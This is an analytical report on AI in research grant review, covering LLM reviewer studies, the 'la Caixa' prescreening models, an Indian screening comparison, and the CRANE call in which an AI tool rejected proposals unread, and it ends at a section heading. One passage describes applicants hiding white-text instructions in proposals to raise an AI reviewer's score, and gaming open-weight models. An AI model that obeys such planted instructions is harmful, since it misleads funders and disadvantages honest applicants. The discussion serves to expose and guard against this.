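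The model caught 29% of the defects when it reviewed each proposal one group of sections at a time, compared with 17% when it read the whole proposal at once. The researchers also simulated a panel, in which five "personas", including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, wrote reviews and ranked each other's work before a chair combined them. This cost far more and also caught 17%. Its scores for the same proposal varied about as much from run to run as those from a single reading. Personas that run on the same model probably miss many of the same things, which would explain why adding them helped so little.

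Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, in *Silicon Reviewers*, propose a more careful kind of simulated panel. They would train AI agents on experts' past evaluations, check the panel's choices against real decisions, and then use it to test reforms such as partial lotteries. This would be much cheaper than experimenting on a live call. It is still only a proposal, and they acknowledge that AI might not capture how a group behaves, which is a serious weakness for studying deliberation. In the mock NIH panels, for example, one remark from a chair led three reviewers to change their scores. Researchers would learn little about what the meeting contributed from a simulation that missed such moments.

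### Stronger models and UKRI's own trial

The models in all of these studies were far weaker than the leading models of December 2026. The results show what a funder could expect from a small or inexpensive model of 2025, and a current one might do much better. The best model's correlation with the UKRI reviewers' average was 0.26, well below the ceiling of about 0.70.

The nearest thing to a test with newer models is *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), in which people and LLMs scored 70 one-page research proposals from student teams. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the test, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the average human score, and the older GPT-4.1 had 0.42. Individual human reviewers reached 0.58, but that figure is heavily inflated because each reviewer's own score was part of the average. If three reviewers gave scores at random, each would still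 have a correlation of 0.58 with the average of the three.

The LLMs' scores were closest to the reviewers' on detail and clarity, and further away on novelty and feasibility. Clarity was the LLMs' weak point in the test with planted defects, but noticing that someone has deleted an explanation is harder than giving a fairly clear proposal a sensible score for clarity.

In *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* (2026), UKRI announced a retrospective trial that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions UKRI made. The trial is one of eight planned changes to how UKRI assesses grants. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

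The trial could show whether current models agree with UKRI's decisions more than Gemma agreed with its reviewers. It would be less useful for testing whether a model is better than the reviewers, because it would count every disagreement against the model. UKRI could learn more by following up the disagreements, for instance by asking new experts to judge those applications without knowing whether the model or the reviewers had favoured them.

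The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi's leadership in AI for Metascience* describes a separate project that will simulate several ways of using AI alongside reviewers, including AI-assisted shortlisting and combining human and AI reviews. The researchers will study how each affects the ranking and the reviewers' workload.

### When applicants use AI too

Applicants can use LLMs more freely than reviewers can, and they are submitting more applications. James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees of University College London analysed data from 12 funders and found that applications rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2025 (*New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, Times Higher Education, 2026). If the number of grants stays the same, a rise of that size reduces a one-in-five chance of success to about one in eight.

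AI is probably only part of the reason applications have risen. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years, a period that began well before ChatGPT, while the number of grants halved. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances, which put researchers under more pressure to win grants. The European Research Council received about 60% more applications for its latest early-career grants, but it had also widened eligibility (Think Ordo!, 2026, *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus*).

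AI may also be making proposals more alike. *AI Helps Prepare Grant Applications but Narrows the Diversity of Scientific Ideas* (Kovalenko, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 applications to two US government funders and 131,000 grants awarded between 2021 and 2025. The more of a proposal AI appeared to have written, the more closely the proposal resembled work that had already won funding. A decision aid trained on past awards might favour such proposals and so make future ones even more alike.

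Rees expects AI to raise the quality of the weakest applications without improving the best, which would make them harder to tell apart. If AI halved the real variance in quality between the UKRI proposals and reviewers' errors stayed the same, the correlation between two reviewers would fall from 0.24 to 0.14, and the reliability of an average of three reviews, by the Spearman-Brown formula, would fall from 0.49 to 0.32. But if AI mainly evens out the writing, it could help reviewers see the ideas more clearly, especially in proposals by people who are not writing in their first language.

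The evidence so far on whether AI helps applicants win funding is mixed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined funded and unfunded proposals from two large US universities. It found that NIH proposals with more AI-written text were more likely to succeed, even among proposals by the same researcher. It found no clear link at the National Science Foundation. The NIH result does not prove that AI improved the proposals, since researchers may also have worked harder on the ones where they used it.

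LLM reviewers might favour AI-assisted writing more than people do. In the student experiment, GPT-4.1 scored proposals an average of 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale if the team had used AI, while human reviewers gave both groups the same average score. However, the two groups had mostly worked on different research questions, and the gap between GPT-4.1's preference and the reviewers' could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

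Much newer models show a similar preference when reviewing research papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all gave higher scores to papers written by LLMs than to matched papers written by people. For the 15 pairs where the LLM reviewers' preference was strongest, human judges chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the LLM-written one 33% of the time. The disagreement would be smaller across all pairs, because these were the most extreme, but the result suggests that stronger models will not automatically remove the bias.

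Some applicants may also try to manipulate the model directly by hiding instructions to give a high score in a proposal, for example in white text on a white background. A person reading the page would not see the instructions, but software that converts the file to plain text passes them on to the model. Funders can search files for text that is not visible on the page. TRUST-AI-PR, a project that begins in December 2026, will look for weaknesses in AI-assisted review and test ways of protecting it.

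Applicants can also game a model without using hidden text. If a funder uses an open-weight model, applicants can download it, score their own drafts and revise until the score rises. A rule against hidden text wouldn't stop this, and Rees says that attempts to detect AI writing produce many false positives. The applicants in the UKRI study wrote for human readers in 2023 and had no reason to game a model, so the same model might agree with reviewers less once applicants start writing for it.

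## The "la Caixa" Foundation: a model flags weak proposals and people can reinstate them

None of the models in the UKRI study affected a real decision. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, has used language models since 2023 to help remove proposals from its main biomedical call, CaixaResearch Health. The call awards about €25 million a year to projects led from Spain or Portugal. A single organisation can receive up to €500,000 and a consortium up to €1 million. The call funds 4% to 7% of proposals.

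Reviewers had complained that the foundation often sent them weak and immature proposals. The foundation pays its reviewers, but Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that it mainly wanted to reduce their workload, not to save money.

### How the screen works

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe the system. They work for the foundation and two of its contractors. The screen has four steps:

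1. The technical team trains three language models on past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them, from 1 to 8. The models see the scientific text but no personal data and nothing about the team's record.
2. Each model puts every new proposal into one of three classes. In 2023 the bottom class was for predicted scores below 5.54, the middle class ran from 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class was for anything higher.
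3. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class.
4. Two checkers, experienced evaluators who have sat on the call's selection committees, read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to peer review with the rest.

At least three experts then score each remaining proposal. A committee interviews the applicants behind the best 17 or 18 proposals in each of five fields and makes the final ranking.

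The models are versions of BioLinkBERT and BioELECTRA, which other researchers had already trained on biomedical text. They sort text rather than write it, although the news outlet Science|Business called the system generative AI. They are much smaller than current LLMs and run on private servers, which keeps the proposals confidential.

The models predict whether reviewers will give a proposal a low score, which is a narrow, measurable target. The foundation also had several years of proposals with a similar structure, judged by stable criteria. The same approach did not work for its innovation programme, which had too few past proposals and too many changes in format and criteria. For its new HealthCare Research call, the foundation describes only a check of formal requirements before peer review.

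### The hidden trial

In 2022 the foundation ran the models alongside the call without using the results. All 546 eligible proposals went through ordinary peer review, so the foundation could later see how those the screen would have removed had fared. The three models agreed on flagging 116 proposals. The checkers reinstated 30, which left 86 for removal. One of the 86 won a grant.

The checkers also read the proposals that only one or two models had put in the bottom class, and 13 that no model had put there. They would have discarded one of the 13, which also won a grant. In the live system they could not have discarded it, because checkers see only flagged proposals. Both projects were very different from what usually succeeds in the call. The flagged one also got mixed reviews from the experts who scored it in full, because some thought its impact would be too local.

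Carbonell Cortés and colleagues do not give the number of grants in 2022, but later rounds had about 30. If there were 30, flagging 116 proposals at random would have caught about six of the winners, so catching only one suggests that the model did better than random. How much better is harder to tell. If the model's and reviewers' scores follow bell curves, a model with a correlation of only 0.26 with reviewers, like the Gemma model at UKRI, would have flagged two or three winners on average, and could easily have flagged just one by luck.

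The checkers' contribution is less impressive. None of the 30 proposals they reinstated reached the interviews. In 2023, the first live round, they reinstated 35, of which one reached the interviews and none won a grant. At the call's usual success rate, these 65 proposals would have won about four grants, so they seem to have been weak. The checkers also missed the only flagged project that won a grant in the two rounds with published outcomes. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues nevertheless say the reinstated proposals highlight the importance of the checkers.

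### Four live rounds

The figures below come from "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2023) and the editions for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Round | Submitted | Flagged | Reinstated | Removed | Reviewed | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 430 | 33 |
| 2024 | 580 | not given | not given | 41 | 535 | 29 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 638 | 34 |
| 2026 | 800 | not given | not given | 78 | 721 | 32 |

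(In 2024 four more proposals failed the format check, and in 2026 one applicant withdrew after the models flagged the proposal.)

The foundation's page for 2025 does not give the number of proposals the models flagged. The figures 122 and 46 come from a *Nature* news story excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, and the difference between them matches the 76 removals on the foundation's page.

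The amount of reviewing has grown despite the screen. The foundation used 195 experts in 2023 and 338 in 2026, who reviewed six or seven proposals each on average in both years. Without the screen, it would have needed about 37 more experts in 2026.

The foundation also lost its best check on its own errors when the screen went live. Nobody has fully reviewed the 258 proposals the screen removed over these four rounds, so nobody knows whether any of them would have won. The problem could grow, because the team retrains the models every year and plans to count removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though they have no scores. If the models wrongly flag a certain kind of project and the checkers agree, next year's models will be trained to classify such projects as weak.

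The foundation could fix both problems by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to full review every year. Winners are rare, so measuring the success rate of flagged proposals would take years. If 20 a year went to review for five years and none won, the foundation could only conclude that the true rate was probably below 3%. It could learn much sooner whether the models were making systematic mistakes by comparing the sample's review scores with those of other proposals.

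### When it pays to remove a proposal

A funder can decide whether to remove a flagged proposal by comparing the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the chance that the proposal deserves funding, L the loss from missing it if it does, and c the cost of a full review. Removing the proposal costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs c, and if the review recognises a good proposal, nothing else is lost. The funder should therefore remove the proposal only if

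pL < c, or equivalently p < c/L.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues put the cost of the whole selection process at about 3% of the programme's funding. In 2023 that was roughly €760,000, or about €1,500 per proposal submitted. This figure overstates c because it includes the interviews and because two checkers must still read a flagged proposal before anyone can remove it. The best available estimate of p is 1.2%, based on the trial's one winner among 86 removals.

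L is the hardest to estimate. The average grant in 2023 was about €770,000, but missing a good project does not lose that much, because the money goes to another project. L is the difference in value between the missed project and its replacement. If a typical funded project is worth what it costs, the rule gives these limits:

| How much more the missed project is worth than its replacement | Remove only if p is below |
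|---|---|
| A whole grant (€770,000) | 0.2% |
| A quarter of a grant (€190,000) | 0.8% |
| A tenth of a grant (€77,000) | 2% |
| A twentieth of a grant (€38,500) | 4% |

With p at 1.2%, the foundation breaks even when the difference is about €129,000, or 17% of a grant. If missed projects are typically better than their replacements by more than that, it should review every proposal. But p is very uncertain, because a single winner among 86 is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 6%. At 6%, the screen would be worthwhile only if the difference were below about 3% of a grant.

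The interviews offer a clue about L. In 2020 they moved proposals by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 from where the reviewers' scores had put them. If the interview ranking had no connection at all with the earlier one, the average move among n proposals would be

(n² − 1)/(3n),

which is 3.97 places when n is 12. So among the finalists, the reviewers' scores gave almost no indication of how the committee would rank them.

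The foundation takes this as evidence that the interviews are essential. They may be, since a committee can learn things from an applicant that are not in the proposal. But the same thing would happen if the finalists were about equally good and the committee ranked them almost at random. In that case, replacing a missed project with the next in line loses little, and the screen is easy to justify. If the interviews do find large differences, L is larger and the case for the screen is weaker. Following up the finalists who narrowly won and narrowly lost would help show which explanation is right.

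The rule applies to each proposal as well as to the average. A strange proposal with a 1% chance of deserving a grant might be worth reviewing because it could be far better than its replacement, even though a dull one with the same chance may be safe to remove. The checkers should therefore consider how much the foundation might lose by removing a proposal, as well as how likely the proposal is to win.

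The foundation has since made the consequences of a false rejection worse for applicants. Under "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for the 2025 call, people whose proposals the screen removed could apply again the following year. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars the leader and principal investigators of a removed proposal from leading one in the next round, so a good team removed by mistake can now lose two chances at funding. Applicants with low peer-review scores face the same bar, but at least three experts have read their proposals in full. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote that applicants must have a way to contest a removal, but the 2025 rules allowed no appeal.

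### The evaluators' objections

After the trial, the foundation showed the checkers the results at a workshop, and they raised several objections.

One concern was that a model trained on past proposals will mark down projects that are unlike them, although the call's rules encourage unconventional approaches. The foundation replied that recognising such projects is the checkers' job, and the checkers asked for guidelines that stressed this. The checkers would have discarded two winning projects, both of them unusual, though two cases are not much evidence. If people and models tend to undervalue the same projects, the human check is weakest for unconventional proposals, where the foundation most needs it.

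The checkers also worried that the models would learn the prejudices of past reviewers, and that a proposal's text might reveal the writer's gender or mother tongue even without personal data. The foundation said it had studied earlier rounds and found no systematic bias, and that it was working to involve a wider range of reviewers.

The results pages allow a rough check for gender differences. From 2023 to 2026, 10.3% of proposals led by women and 10.0% of those led by men dropped out before peer review, nearly all because of the screen. Of the proposals that reached peer review, 13% of the women's and 17% of the men's got to the interviews, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01). Reviewers' bias could explain it, but so could differences in seniority or subject. Either way, these reviews supply the scores for training the next models. In 2025 and 2026, the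 early dropout rate was 11.5% for women's proposals and 9.0% for men's, whereas men's proposals had the higher rate in the previous two years. Each of these early gaps could easily be due to chance, but the foundation should keep monitoring the rates.

Another objection was that knowing about the flag would bias checkers against a proposal before they had read it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that the flag does influence checkers, and that this may explain why two of them agreed to discard the flagged project that later won. Their answer is to remind checkers that wrongly reinstating a proposal is a much less serious mistake than wrongly removing one.

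The checkers do not approve everything the models suggest. They reinstated 26% of flagged proposals in the trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. They had discussed hiding the flags, but the foundation said this would force them to read each proposal as carefully as a full reviewer would. A compromise would be to mix in many unflagged proposals without identifying them, and compare how often the checkers discard each kind. The trial's 13 unflagged proposals were too few for this comparison.

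Many checkers also doubted that the savings were worth the trouble. In 2025 the screen saved reviewers 228 full reviews (three for each removed proposal) but required 244 shorter readings (two for each flagged proposal). If a short reading takes a quarter as long as a full review, the net saving was about 8% of the reviewing. The selection budget is 3% of the funding, and removing 11% of the proposals saves at most 11% of that budget, or about €85,000. The foundation replied that any reduction in reviewers' workload helps, and that a screen proven on this call could be used on larger ones, where it would save more.

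Some of the checkers suggested replacing peer review with a lottery among the proposals that pass the screen. The foundation has a strong reply. About 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, so a lottery at that point would give about ten of the 34 grants to immature projects. The foundation also ruled out a lottery after peer review because the interviews change the ranking so much. This reply is weaker, since a committee choosing at random among equally good finalists would change the ranking just as much.

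Finally, the checkers asked what criteria the models use. The models have none, because they only detect statistical similarities with past proposals. The technical team tries to explain a flag by running the models on one section at a time, then on the whole text minus one section. For one proposal, leaving out the section on ethical and social issues improved the result. From this, the applicant can learn which section lowered the result, but not what was wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's major limitation.

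Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, announced plans to improve explanations and give the public access to the algorithm. Public access would make the models easier to game, but this would do less harm here than in a system that picks winners. A bad proposal that passes the screen still faces peer review, and it does not push out another proposal at the screening stage because the screen has no quota. Public access would also let applicants find out that a draft looks weak before they submit it and risk a ban.

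### Keywords against a language model in India

The "la Caixa" screen flags about a fifth of proposals at most. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested much deeper cuts, with nobody checking the results. It compared two ways of screening 959 proposals to an Indian national funding programme. A committee had already sent 323 of them to peer review and rejected the other 636.

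One method used lists of keywords that experts had written to reflect the call's priorities, which favoured policy research over technology. It accepted or rejected each proposal based on which keywords appeared in the proposal's stated objectives. The other method asked an LLM, which the paper does not name, whether the objectives fitted the call's themes. It also automatically rejected proposals containing certain phrases outside the call's scope.

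The keyword lists wrongly rejected 68 of the proposals that the committee wanted, and the LLM method rejected 175. The LLM method let through fewer unwanted proposals, 96 compared with 115 for the keyword lists. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that the extra wrong rejections outweigh this gain, because peer reviewers can still reject a weak proposal but never see one that the screen has removed. They therefore judge a screen mainly by its recall, the share of wanted proposals that it keeps.

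Recall can mislead on its own, since a screen that removes nothing has a recall of 100%. It is more informative when compared with the recall from removing the same number of proposals at random. In the table, a wanted proposal is one that won a grant in the "la Caixa" trial or, in India, one that the committee sent to peer review. The "la Caixa" figure assumes 30 grants.

| Screen | Removed | Recall | Recall if removed at random |
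|---|---|---|---|
| "la Caixa" trial, after human checks | 16% | 97% | 84% |
| Indian keyword lists | 61% | 79% | 39% |
| Indian LLM method | 75% | 46% | 25% |

Both Indian methods did much better than chance, but each rejected many proposals that the committee wanted. Whether those losses are acceptable depends on the break-even rule. The committee wanted 11.5% of the 589 proposals that the keyword lists rejected. If one in ten of those wanted proposals would eventually have won funding, p would be about 1.2% for the keyword lists, the same as in the "la Caixa" trial, and about 2.4% for the LLM method.

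The result is weak evidence against LLMs in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues designed the LLM method to be conservative, and its fixed rules, rather than the model, may have caused some of the rejections. A different prompt, or a score instead of a yes or no, would have let the funder choose a less strict cutoff. The keyword lists also only had to recognise a topic, which is easier than judging quality. The paper does not report testing them on new proposals, so they may do worse in the next call.

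With the keyword lists, staff can show an applicant exactly which words led to a rejection, and correct the list if it was wrong. But applicants who learn the words can add them to their proposals.

The Indian programme could also require agreement between methods, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does with its three models. The keyword lists and the LLM method had 495 rejections in common. Removing only these proposals would have lost at most 68 wanted ones, or about 37 (7.5% of the removals) if the two methods made their mistakes independently. With the keyword lists alone, 11.5% of the removals would have been mistakes, but peer reviewers would have had 94 fewer proposals to read.

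## The CRANE call: proposals rejected by AI alone

The "la Caixa" Foundation's models cannot remove a proposal unless two people have read it and agreed. In the summer of 2026, a much smaller British call had no such check, and an AI tool rejected half the proposals before anyone read them.

### The events of 2026

CRANE is a network of cyber security researchers funded until 2030 by EPSRC, one of UKRI's research councils. On 15 June CRANE (2026) published a call for pilot projects lasting up to nine months. It had about £580,000, enough for 11 awards of £50,000, the largest on offer, or 58 of £10,000. Proposals were due by 31 July and CRANE expected to announce results by 11 September, so it had six weeks to review them.

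On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals, to the dismay of academics. Ten days later, its *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would review all the applications again, and that academics had criticised UKRI as well. CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page lists the call as closed and announces no awards from it.

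The call document does not give the tool's name, its criteria or the share of proposals it might reject. The best guide to how many strong proposals the triage may have rejected is therefore how well other models have matched reviewers. If scores follow bell curves, a tool that agreed with reviewers only as well as the Gemma model did in the UKRI study would have rejected about a third of the proposals that reviewers would have ranked in the top tenth. At the level of agreement typical of the Oak Ridge study, it would have rejected about a tenth of them.

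The reassessment could show how good the tool was. If the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected, CRANE will in effect repeat the kind of hidden trial the "la Caixa" Foundation ran before its screen went live. A useless tool would have rejected about half of the eventual winners. If CRANE makes 20 awards, such a tool would have only about a 2% chance of having rejected five or fewer of the winners. CRANE should publish how many winners the tool had rejected, whatever the result.

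Applicants also lose time if the process starts again. CRANE projects were supposed to begin by December 2026 and end by June 2027, and early-career researchers could request their own salaries.

### What the call document allowed

CRANE's call document had warned applicants, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", but added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Slides from CRANE (2026) said only that it might use AI in its evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations".

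On a narrow reading, the clause permits what happened, because triage is a kind of initial assessment and the panel could still rank the proposals that got through. But the same document made the panel responsible for identifying unfundable applications, and an AI did that for half of the proposals. The promise of accountability was not kept either, because no reviewer was accountable for proposals that nobody reviewed. Most applicants would probably have taken the clause to mean that AI would help the reviewers, for example by summarising proposals.

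CRANE also said that its process would be broadly consistent with EPSRC's practice. In 2024 UKRI had told its assessors not to use generative AI to assess applications, so applicants who knew the usual rules had even less reason to expect an AI to reject their proposals.

One of the call's three themes was research on how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

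### The seven criteria

Mechanical rules could check some of CRANE's conditions without AI. Applicants had to be members, could lead only one proposal, had to send an expression of interest by 13 July and had to keep within a word limit. Anyone who fails such a condition can see why. But somebody has to write the rules correctly. The call document gives the full cost of a project receiving £20,000 as £22,500 in one place and £25,000 in another, and only the second figure fits CRANE's policy of paying 80%. A program that enforced the first figure would have rejected correct budgets.

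The seven assessment criteria as a whole, by contrast, fail all four tests for well-defined parameters. The panel was to rank proposals by "overall quality", which nobody can measure. Applicants could use any format, so the inputs were hard to compare. CRANE published no weights for the criteria. It also had no finished pilot projects to learn from, because this was the main call of its first phase. Still, a fixed rule could check parts of some criteria.

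| Criterion | What a fixed rule could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the call | Whether the subject is cyber security | Whether an unlisted topic belongs |
| Research quality and novelty | Very little | Whether the method suits the question and the idea is new |
| Importance of the threat | Nothing | How much the threat matters |
| Deliverability | Dates and staff time | Whether this team can finish in nine months |
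| Outputs and legacy | Whether the proposal names any outputs | Whether anyone will use them |
| Value for money | Arithmetic and spending limits | Whether the results are worth the price |
| Responsible research | Whether the proposal lists the approvals it needs | Whether the plan deals with the risks |

Fit to the call is the best defined criterion, and in the test with planted defects the model was best at matching proposals to calls. But CRANE described its themes as examples and welcomed work on policy, ethics and human behaviour, so a strict topic filter would have contradicted the call. The applicants were all members of a cyber security network, and few of them can have sent proposals about something else. A rule about fit alone therefore seems unlikely to have removed half of the proposals.

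Assessments of deliverability are forecasts, which CRANE will be able to check. Grant holders must report each month on whether they are on schedule, and the final payment depends on their delivering what they agreed. By mid-2027 CRANE should know which projects finished, but it will have data on 58 projects at most, all of which had already passed selection. Dawes recommended 15 to 20 past cases per cue, so CRANE could fit weights for three cues at best.

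Scoring deliverability can also be unfair to neglected subjects. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two projects on AI-driven news. One concerns a language with few speakers and might need its first year to create the conditions for research, while the other concerns English and already has its data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels keep choosing projects for their readiness, past neglect of the smaller language will keep it poorly studied. This problem is particularly relevant to CRANE because the call explicitly welcomed speculative and adventurous proposals.

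The importance of a threat is partly a value judgement, and a general instruction to score importance leaves the choice of values to the AI. CRANE's leaders could instead have stated how much they cared about, say, hospitals compared with drones, and experts could then have rated each proposal on those points, following the method Hammond and Adelman used for the Denver bullets.

CRANE could have used its own document to defend a triage that removed only proposals that broke the formal conditions or were plainly off topic. This would probably have removed far fewer than half of the proposals.

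### The law on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

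The article protects individuals and applies only to their personal data. A grant proposal probably counts as personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Nowak case that a candidate's exam answers do, and a proposal describing a named researcher's plans and track record is quite similar to them.

A funder can't avoid the article by having someone approve the machine's list without reading it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. The "la Caixa" Foundation is in a safer legal position because its checkers read the flagged proposals and often reinstate them.

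It is much less clear whether losing a grant is significant enough. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. A professor who misses out on £10,000 for a side project has probably not suffered a comparable loss, but an early-career researcher who loses a salary might have. Another complication is that the money formally goes to the university, which has no rights under Article 22.

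Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may generally make significant decisions this way, provided they inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A proposal can easily contain such data, for instance if an applicant mentions an illness to explain a gap in publications.

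British law probably would have let CRANE use AI alone to reject proposals if it had told the applicants and offered them a human review. The call document doesn't set out a way to challenge a decision. Whether CRANE broke the law depends on whether the rejections were significant enough for the law to apply and on what it told the rejected applicants.

The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, including university admissions, recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits. Research grants are not listed, although a fellowship that amounts to a job, or a funded doctoral place, might fall under recruitment or education. People affected by a listed system will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision, but these duties have not yet taken effect. A European funder that used AI to reject ordinary project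 grants would therefore face more legal risk under the GDPR than under the Act. The Act would not normally apply to a British network choosing among British proposals.

### What applicants are owed

The strongest argument against CRANE's triage is about what a funder owes its applicants, however accurate its tool is. An applicant for £50,000 could write up to 4,000 words, cost the project and get a senior colleague to sign it off. A funder that asks for this much work arguably owes the applicant a person's attention, reasons for the decision and a way to correct a mistake. If no person made the decision, nobody has to defend it, and although an LLM can produce reasons, they may not describe what led to its score.

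Defenders of automation can reply that panels often don't provide these things either. NIH panels discuss only about half of their applications, and UKRI reviewers agree with each other only weakly. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, Munger sees no evidence that grant evaluators can tell "mature" proposals from "immature" ones, and cites an analysis of Marie Curie applications by Martin Bulla and Peter Mikula as evidence that they cannot.

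The volume of applications strengthens this reply. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports a 142% rise in Marie Curie applications. In the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, researchers warn that grant systems will collapse unless funders find new ways to manage demand and assess quality. They think a ban on applicants' use of AI would probably be unenforceable, and they want funders to use AI to redesign the system. A human panel that has too little time for each proposal may make its decisions without giving applicants much attention.

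Unlike a panel, a well-tested rule can also treat identical proposals identically in a way that outsiders can check. A funder could keep a signed and dated record linking each proposal to the exact model, instructions and scoring guide that produced its score. An auditor could then confirm that every applicant was scored the same way, without the funder having to publish the proposals or the scoring method.

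This is a good defence of a rule that the funder has tested and disclosed, but CRANE's call document described neither a rule nor a test. And an LLM counts as a mechanical rule only if the funder fixes its version and settings so that the same proposal always gets the same score.

Much of the disagreement is about why a human reading matters. If it matters because people catch the machine's mistakes, a funder can measure how many they catch, and may find very few. None of the proposals that the "la Caixa" checkers reinstated in the first two rounds won a grant. If applicants are owed a human reading as a matter of respect, no machine can replace it, however accurate, but a hurried skim by a tired reviewer does little to fulfill that duty.

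In Indonesia, villagers complained nearly three times as often about the formula as about the meeting, although the meeting was no more accurate. Such complaints would also be a practical problem for CRANE, because it recruits its reviewers from the same membership as its applicants and needs their goodwill.

A right of appeal would meet some of the objections and cost less than reading every proposal in full. But the budget is fixed, so appeals have to be settled before the awards go out, while there is still money to give. If only those who complain get a human reading, the system also favours applicants who are confident or have spare time. A funder could deal with both problems by offering every rejected applicant a human check before it makes awards, and by reading a random sample of the rejections whether or not anyone complains. CRANE's decision to reassess everyone is fair to applicants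 who did not complain, but it is an expensive way to fix the problem afterwards.

### What funders allow

The first rules on AI in grant review mostly banned reviewers from using it. In 2023 the Australian Research Council banned its assessors from using AI. According to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could "compromise integrity"*, one researcher had become suspicious after finding "regenerate response", a ChatGPT button label, at the bottom of some feedback. NIH also barred its reviewers that year from using generative AI to write critiques, mainly to protect confidentiality. In 2025 it announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI and would limit each researcher to six applications a year.

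These bans are aimed at reviewers who paste confidential proposals into public chatbots, but they don't settle whether a funder may run its own tool on a secure computer. The European Research Council's *AI and the future of research funding* announces a joint report with Science Europe, an association of research organisations, on the use of AI in writing and evaluating proposals. The report also identifies areas for international cooperation.

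UKRI has chosen to test AI on old applications first, in a retrospective trial, one of its eight measures of September 2026. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes another UKRI-funded project that uses past applications, both funded and unfunded, so the AI's mistakes harm nobody. CRANE, which also spent UKRI's money, used AI on live applications.

Two of the other measures relate directly to what went wrong at CRANE. UKRI will try a weighted multi-criteria assessment, meant to balance excellence against the strategic aims of each call. If it publishes the weights in advance, applicants will know how much each criterion counts, unlike CRANE's applicants.

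UKRI will also test triage by its own staff, who may reject applications before peer review. It is developing the test with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. Applicants would get a decision from a person who is accountable for it. But staff usually know less about a subject than its reviewers do, so their triage is not necessarily more accurate than an AI's. UKRI could compare the two by having both triage the same past applications.

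The remaining measures have less to do with who makes the decision. UKRI wants more distributed peer review, more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess a call, and interviews for higher-risk awards. It will also make fewer, longer awards for government priorities, so there will be fewer competitions, with more at stake in each. Couch (2026), in *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, asks which researchers these changes will squeeze out. At an event Salmon reported on, Hetan Shah, the head of the British Academy, said that bigger is not always better in the humanities and social sciences.

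The last measure, demand management, limits the number of applications. Salmon describes one UKRI call that capped each university's applications according to its number of research staff, and another that let each organisation lead only one application. UKRI hopes to halve its processing times by 2031, and caps are a simple way to help. But they move the triage into universities, and a UKRI-commissioned review found anecdotal evidence that some universities are less experienced at selection and make worse choices. A researcher whose university puts forward someone else's idea has no UKRI decision to appeal.

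## MIT Solve and Stanford Impact Labs: showing reviewers the machine's assessment

CRANE could have shown its AI tool's verdicts to reviewers and let them decide. Funders often prefer this arrangement because a person stays responsible for each decision. But a reviewer who accepts nearly every verdict provides little scrutiny, and the funder may not notice. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social entrepreneurs, has tested how much seeing a verdict influences reviewers. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, withheld its AI system's reports from decision makers until they had nearly finished shortlisting.

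### The Solve experiment

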